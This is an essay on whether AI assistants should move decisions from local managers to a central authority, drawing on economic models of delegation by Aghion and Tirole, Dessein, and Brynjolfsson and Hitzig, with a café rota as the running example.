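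A good toolkit lets people try something, see what happens and try again. Before spreadsheets, a finance director might have waited days for an assistant to work through each new set of assumptions. With a spreadsheet, she could change a figure herself and immediately notice a pattern that would have meant nothing to the assistant. For the café, the tool might be a grid where the manager drags names between shifts while the software updates the wage bill and marks any shift that breaks somebody's contract. She can move Tom off Saturday without explaining why, or even knowing why, so the tool can make use of her tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words.

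The tool also has to use terms the manager already knows. Restaurant chefs used to send the food company Nestlé sauce recipes that its factories could not reproduce, because factory ingredients and equipment changed the taste. Nestlé's own cooks then had to guess what the chefs wanted. Nestlé solved this by sending chefs pouches of ingredients already processed in its factory, so the factory could exactly reproduce whatever they mixed. In field tests, development time fell from 26 weeks to 3. The manager likewise thinks in names and hours, and would get little from a tool that required her to set a numerical weight for fairness.

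Toolkits can produce only what their designers allowed for, so a grid that always shows seven days will not prompt anyone to consider closing on Mondays. The simulation also covers only what the designers built in, such as wages but not how customers react. Von Hippel adds that a skilled designer still gets better results where performance matters most, and that many users don't care enough about an exact fit to learn a tool. A manager who asked for help because she hates doing rotas may be one of them.

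He expected toolkits to pay off mainly when many customers could share one, since building a toolkit was expensive. That condition may matter less now, because a language model can write software in minutes and can build a tool for a single café.

### When to delegate and when to ask for advice

Economists have studied a similar choice that arises between bosses and subordinates. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who is too busy to look into a proposal usually approves it, because she would probably choose something worse on her own. She then has formal authority while her subordinate has real authority, as when a café manager approves all her assistant's rotas unread.

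In their model, the boss's favourite project is worth *B* to her, while the subordinate's favourite is worth *γB* to her on average, where *γ* measures how well their interests agree. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she keeps the right to decide, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eγB*,

because she picks her own favourite when she is informed and otherwise accepts his. If she gives him the right to decide, she can expect

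*eγB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves *Ee*(1 − *γ*)*B*, which is never negative. Delegating only makes a difference when both of them are informed, and then it leaves her worse off. So if delegating didn't change anyone's behaviour, she should always keep the decision.

Aghion and Tirole argue that the right to decide changes behaviour, because a subordinate whose boss may overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. If *B* is 100, *γ* is 0.8, *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, keeping the decision is worth 58 to the boss and delegating is worth 55. If the right to decide makes the subordinate work harder and raises *e* to 0.7, delegating is worth 65. In the full model, the boss also puts less effort into informing herself once she has delegated, so she has less information but saves time.

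Software presumably doesn't lose interest when somebody overrules it, so this argument gives the café manager little reason to hand decisions to an assistant, apart from saving her time. It gives a café chain a better reason to leave decisions with its managers. If a central system writes all the rotas, the managers have less reason to find out who works well together, and the system may need that information from them.

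A boss can also keep the decision and ask the subordinate for advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this with delegating when the subordinate knows more than the boss but wants something different. Delegating is better as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty.

For example, suppose an area manager decides how many staff a café needs on Saturdays. The right number varies from week to week with a standard deviation of two. The café's manager always knows the number, but she likes to have one person more than needed. The average squared error is 4 if the area manager always picks the average number, and 1 if he delegates the decision to her. Her advice could improve on his guess, but he cannot simply accept it because she has a reason to exaggerate. If she wanted three extra people, the squared error from delegating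 would be 9, and he would do better to pick the average.

Dessein also finds that a boss who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless their conflict of interest with the subordinate is extreme. A veto helps in the off-switch game because the person there knows what the action is worth to her, whereas Dessein's boss knows less than the subordinate whose proposals she can block. The café manager should therefore keep a veto over matters she understands better than her assistant does, such as Saturdays.

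### A headquarters and two café managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI will shift many decisions from local managers to headquarters. One of their examples happens to be a café chain. Their model has a headquarters, two managers and two cafés, and it runs in three stages:

1. The parties agree on who will own the cafés. Ownership brings the right to decide how to use them.
2. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat.
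3. They run the cafés and divide the proceeds according to what each of them adds.

The Shapley value measures what a manager adds. It credits each of the three parties with the increase in value when that party arrives, averaged over all six possible orders of arrival. The managers cannot cooperate without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a given manager arrives before headquarters, she adds only what she could produce alone. In a sixth of the orders, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in the remaining third, she arrives last.

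Let *v* be what an extra hour of her effort adds when she works with headquarters and they have only her café. Two numbers then determine who should own the cafés:

- *λ*, the gain from coordination, is how many times more her hour adds when headquarters directs both cafés together.
- *α*, local autonomy, is the share of *v* that her hour would add if she ran her café without headquarters.

If headquarters owns both cafés, she can produce nothing alone, and her reward for the extra hour is *λv*/6. If she owns her café, it is *v*/6 + *αv*/2. Both cases also include the same reward from the orders in which she arrives last, so it drops out of the comparison. Multiplying by 6/*v* shows that she has a stronger reason to make an effort under central ownership when

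*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters always has a stronger reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. Everyone receives only part of what their effort produces, so they all tend to do too little, and an arrangement that makes them all do more is better. With *α* at 0.2, central ownership is better if *λ* is above 1.6. It can also be better at lower values if headquarters' extra effort matters enough.

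So far, the model has ignored local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it by assuming that a café is worthless to anyone who lacks its manager's knowledge of the area. If the manager can't transfer that knowledge, owning the other café doesn't help headquarters in its dealings with her, because it can't use that café without the other manager. Her reward then no longer includes the gain from coordination, and local ownership is always better. If AI codifies the knowledge so that headquarters can own it together with the café, the original condition applies again. The table shows her reward when *v* is £6, *α* is 0.2 and *λ* is 1.8.

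| The manager's local knowledge | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Does not matter | £1.80 | £1.60 |
| Matters, and only she can have it | £1.00 | £1.60 |
| Matters, but AI has codified it | £1.80 | £1.60 |

Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. If there are *N* cafés and it can handle only *K* of them, central ownership is better when

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

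For ten cafés with *α* at 0.2, centralising decisions is better only if *λ* exceeds about 2.5 when headquarters can handle five of them, or about 1.24 when it can handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI both to raise *K* and to codify knowledge, and both changes favour centralising.

### How far the model applies to assistants

In the model, a manager can hand over local knowledge once, but much of it has to be kept up to date. Omar's evening class, for example, ends in June. Under central ownership, headquarters would need the manager to keep noticing and reporting such changes, and the professionals in the experiment by Song and colleagues were less willing to share their expertise when AI systems would use it.

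*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Matouschek, Alonso and Dessein, 2008) shows that leaving decisions with division managers can be better than giving them to headquarters, even when coordination is extremely important. The managers have private information and favour their own divisions, but as coordination becomes more important, they communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. Headquarters should decide when the managers are biased enough and the need for coordination is large enough.

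For an assistant that serves thousands of independent cafés, *λ* is close to 1, because one café's rota hardly affects another's. The condition for central ownership then fails whenever *α* is above zero, even if AI has codified everything the managers know. In the model, the case for centralising decisions is strong for a chain whose branches share staff and suppliers, but weak for an assistant's developer and its customers.

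Codified knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that local ownership may become feasible where it was not before if headquarters' knowledge becomes transferable, although they expect coordination to favour the centre where decisions depend heavily on each other. The chip makers transferred knowledge this way when they put what they knew about the factory into software for customers. An AI assistant does something similar for the café manager by giving her scheduling and legal knowledge that once only a chain could afford. Von Hippel's argument about repeated use suggests that this kind of knowledge is the most profitable to codify.

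### Evidence that decisions are moving to headquarters

The best example in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter comes from the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each shop would stock.

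They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees made more than half of retail sales in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the economy, companies that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

The two companies are good evidence that computers can move decisions to the centre. The market share figures are weaker evidence, because a chain can double its sales while giving each branch more freedom. Companies may also have grown for reasons unrelated to where they make decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They leave future research to test whether companies that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions.

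They list three forces in the other direction:

- Some knowledge may resist codification, such as physical skills, rare cases and unusual personal preferences. They reply that this contradicts their starting assumption of AI that can do all human cognitive work.
- Even an economy run entirely by AI would make some decisions locally, since signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth before it brakes.
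- Laws may require a human decision, and people may simply want one, for example from a judge passing sentence.

Their first reply is fair for a chapter about a hypothetical technology, but it leaves the chapter with no independent reason to expect AI to learn unusual preferences. The slides also cover the objection that AI could strengthen local decision-makers as much as headquarters. The reply there is that single AI agents have often outperformed groups of agents. This doesn't answer the objection, because a single agent can work for the café manager just as well as for a head office.

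### The case for leaving decisions where they are

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, among others. In its main example, a local business owner asks his bank manager for more time to repay a loan, and the manager senses that something is wrong. She may be responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech or a difference from earlier meetings, but she experiences these as one impression and could not list its parts.

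The essay accepts that a developer could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but someone must first decide what to record. A dataset might include the conversation, some financial figures and whether the client repaid, but leave out the handshake. Those choices reflect a judgement about what matters, which the trained model inherits. The essay argues that such a model can find patterns within its categories but will not detect when the categories stop fitting, because "a reward function can’t evaluate its own weights".

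It also argues that the bank manager pays attention partly because she has something to lose. She has to balance her reputation, her relationship with the client, her duty to the bank and her commercial judgement, and she can't reduce them to one number. But Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a manager who fears for her reputation may refuse a good loan because a default would embarrass her, while nobody would blame her if the business closed quietly. Having something at stake makes people careful about their own interests, which may differ from the bank's or the client's.

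The essay's third argument concerns knowledge that people create by acting. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, and others at the company opposed the idea. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had seen people carry large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. According to the essay, no survey could have revealed the demand, because people came to want the product partly because it existed. This is a good reason for a society to let many people try things at their own risk, but it does not show that only humans can come up with the ideas. An AI system could also propose a strange product, although somebody would still have to sell it to find out whether people want it.

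The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related argument in a 2023 Project Syndicate article. He reads Hayek as chiefly concerned with adapting to change, which requires people to create information as well as use it. A model trained on existing data could therefore do every calculation a market does and still lack the information people create as they adapt. But a current assistant can also read this morning's messages, so its knowledge isn't limited to its training data.

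Acemoglu's political argument holds however much AI can know. He points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s, and used it to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved. More knowledge at the centre would not have saved them. Acemoglu also worries that a large share of humanity may end up getting its information from the same model, and he calls for regulation to keep decisions decentralised. The café manager faces a milder version of this problem. An assistant that knows her lease, staff and habits can serve her better, but anyone who gained control of it could use that knowledge against her.

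### Self-driving cars as a test

Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, but some cars now drive themselves. People who favor moving the knowledge and people who favor moving the decision both have to account for this.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention driverless fleets only briefly, as systems that learn from recorded driving on an industrial scale. The cars support their claim that machines can acquire a tacit skill, since nobody had to write down what drivers know. Polanyi was right that theory does not make a driver, but a machine can still learn from examples. The cars fit the rest of the argument less well. A company gathers drivers' knowledge centrally to train the software, then puts a copy in each car. The car decides for itself when to brake, because a signal from headquarters might arrive too late. The company usually owns the fleet, but the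 passenger still chooses the destination.

Cosmos Institute answers that driving is mostly seeing things and moving in response, within narrow physical limits, whereas the bank manager interprets what people mean. The distinction has some merit, but the essay draws it after self-driving cars had already succeeded. Drivers also interpret people when they judge whether a pedestrian is about to cross, or whether a wave means "go ahead" or "hello". Those who believe machines can't interpret people should name in advance a task that machines will keep failing at. The bank's loans might be a reasonable test, since the bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, though it never learns whether the people it turned down would have.

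Pooling data works well for driverless cars because drivers largely agree on what good driving is, so a lesson from one road is useful on thousands of others. The café manager's preferences about Saturdays are useful in only one café. The success of driverless cars is therefore strong evidence that a machine can learn a tacit skill that many people share, but we can infer very little from it about how a machine could learn a fact that only one person knows.

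### Three separate disputes

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. They need different evidence, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

An experiment could test whether a model can predict local judgement. Before the manager looks at a draft, the assistant could record which names it expects her to cross out, and after six months she could count how often it was right. Spangher and colleagues showed that a model trained on examples can predict judgements better than stated criteria do, so a model may be able to predict her choices even if she can't explain them. It would need enough examples from her, or from people like her.

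A good record of predictions does not show that a model can notice when its categories no longer fit. Suppose something new, such as the council closing the street for a market, affects the rota in one month out of 24. An assistant that gets only that month wrong still scores 96 percent. A fair test would introduce changes that no earlier record mentions and count how often the assistant warns that its usual assumptions may not hold. The benchmark by Elfeki and colleagues comes close to this, but the researchers created its gaps deliberately.

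People also fail to question their own goals, as the opposition to the Walkman inside Sony suggests. A system that cannot question its goals can still learn from someone outside it. If the manager suddenly starts rejecting drafts she would once have accepted, the assistant has evidence that something has changed, even if it can't identify what.

Experiments on accuracy can't settle whether people should keep a decision that a model could make well, because that question concerns who has a right to decide. Aghion and Tirole find that, leaving aside effects on effort, an organisation should delegate decisions that matter a lot to the subordinate and little to the boss, such as how people dress or wear their hair. This suggests that assistants should leave people the choices that shape their own lives and affect others little, however well a developer could predict them. For example, the manager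 may be happy never to think about the milk order again, but she will probably want to decide for herself whether to keep employing her nephew.

Some decisions also depend on a commitment that nobody else can make. Even if an assistant correctly predicts that the manager will close on Mondays, she has not yet chosen to. She may want to talk to her staff first, or see how she feels after a quiet January. The assistant can use its prediction to have the new rota ready when she makes up her mind.
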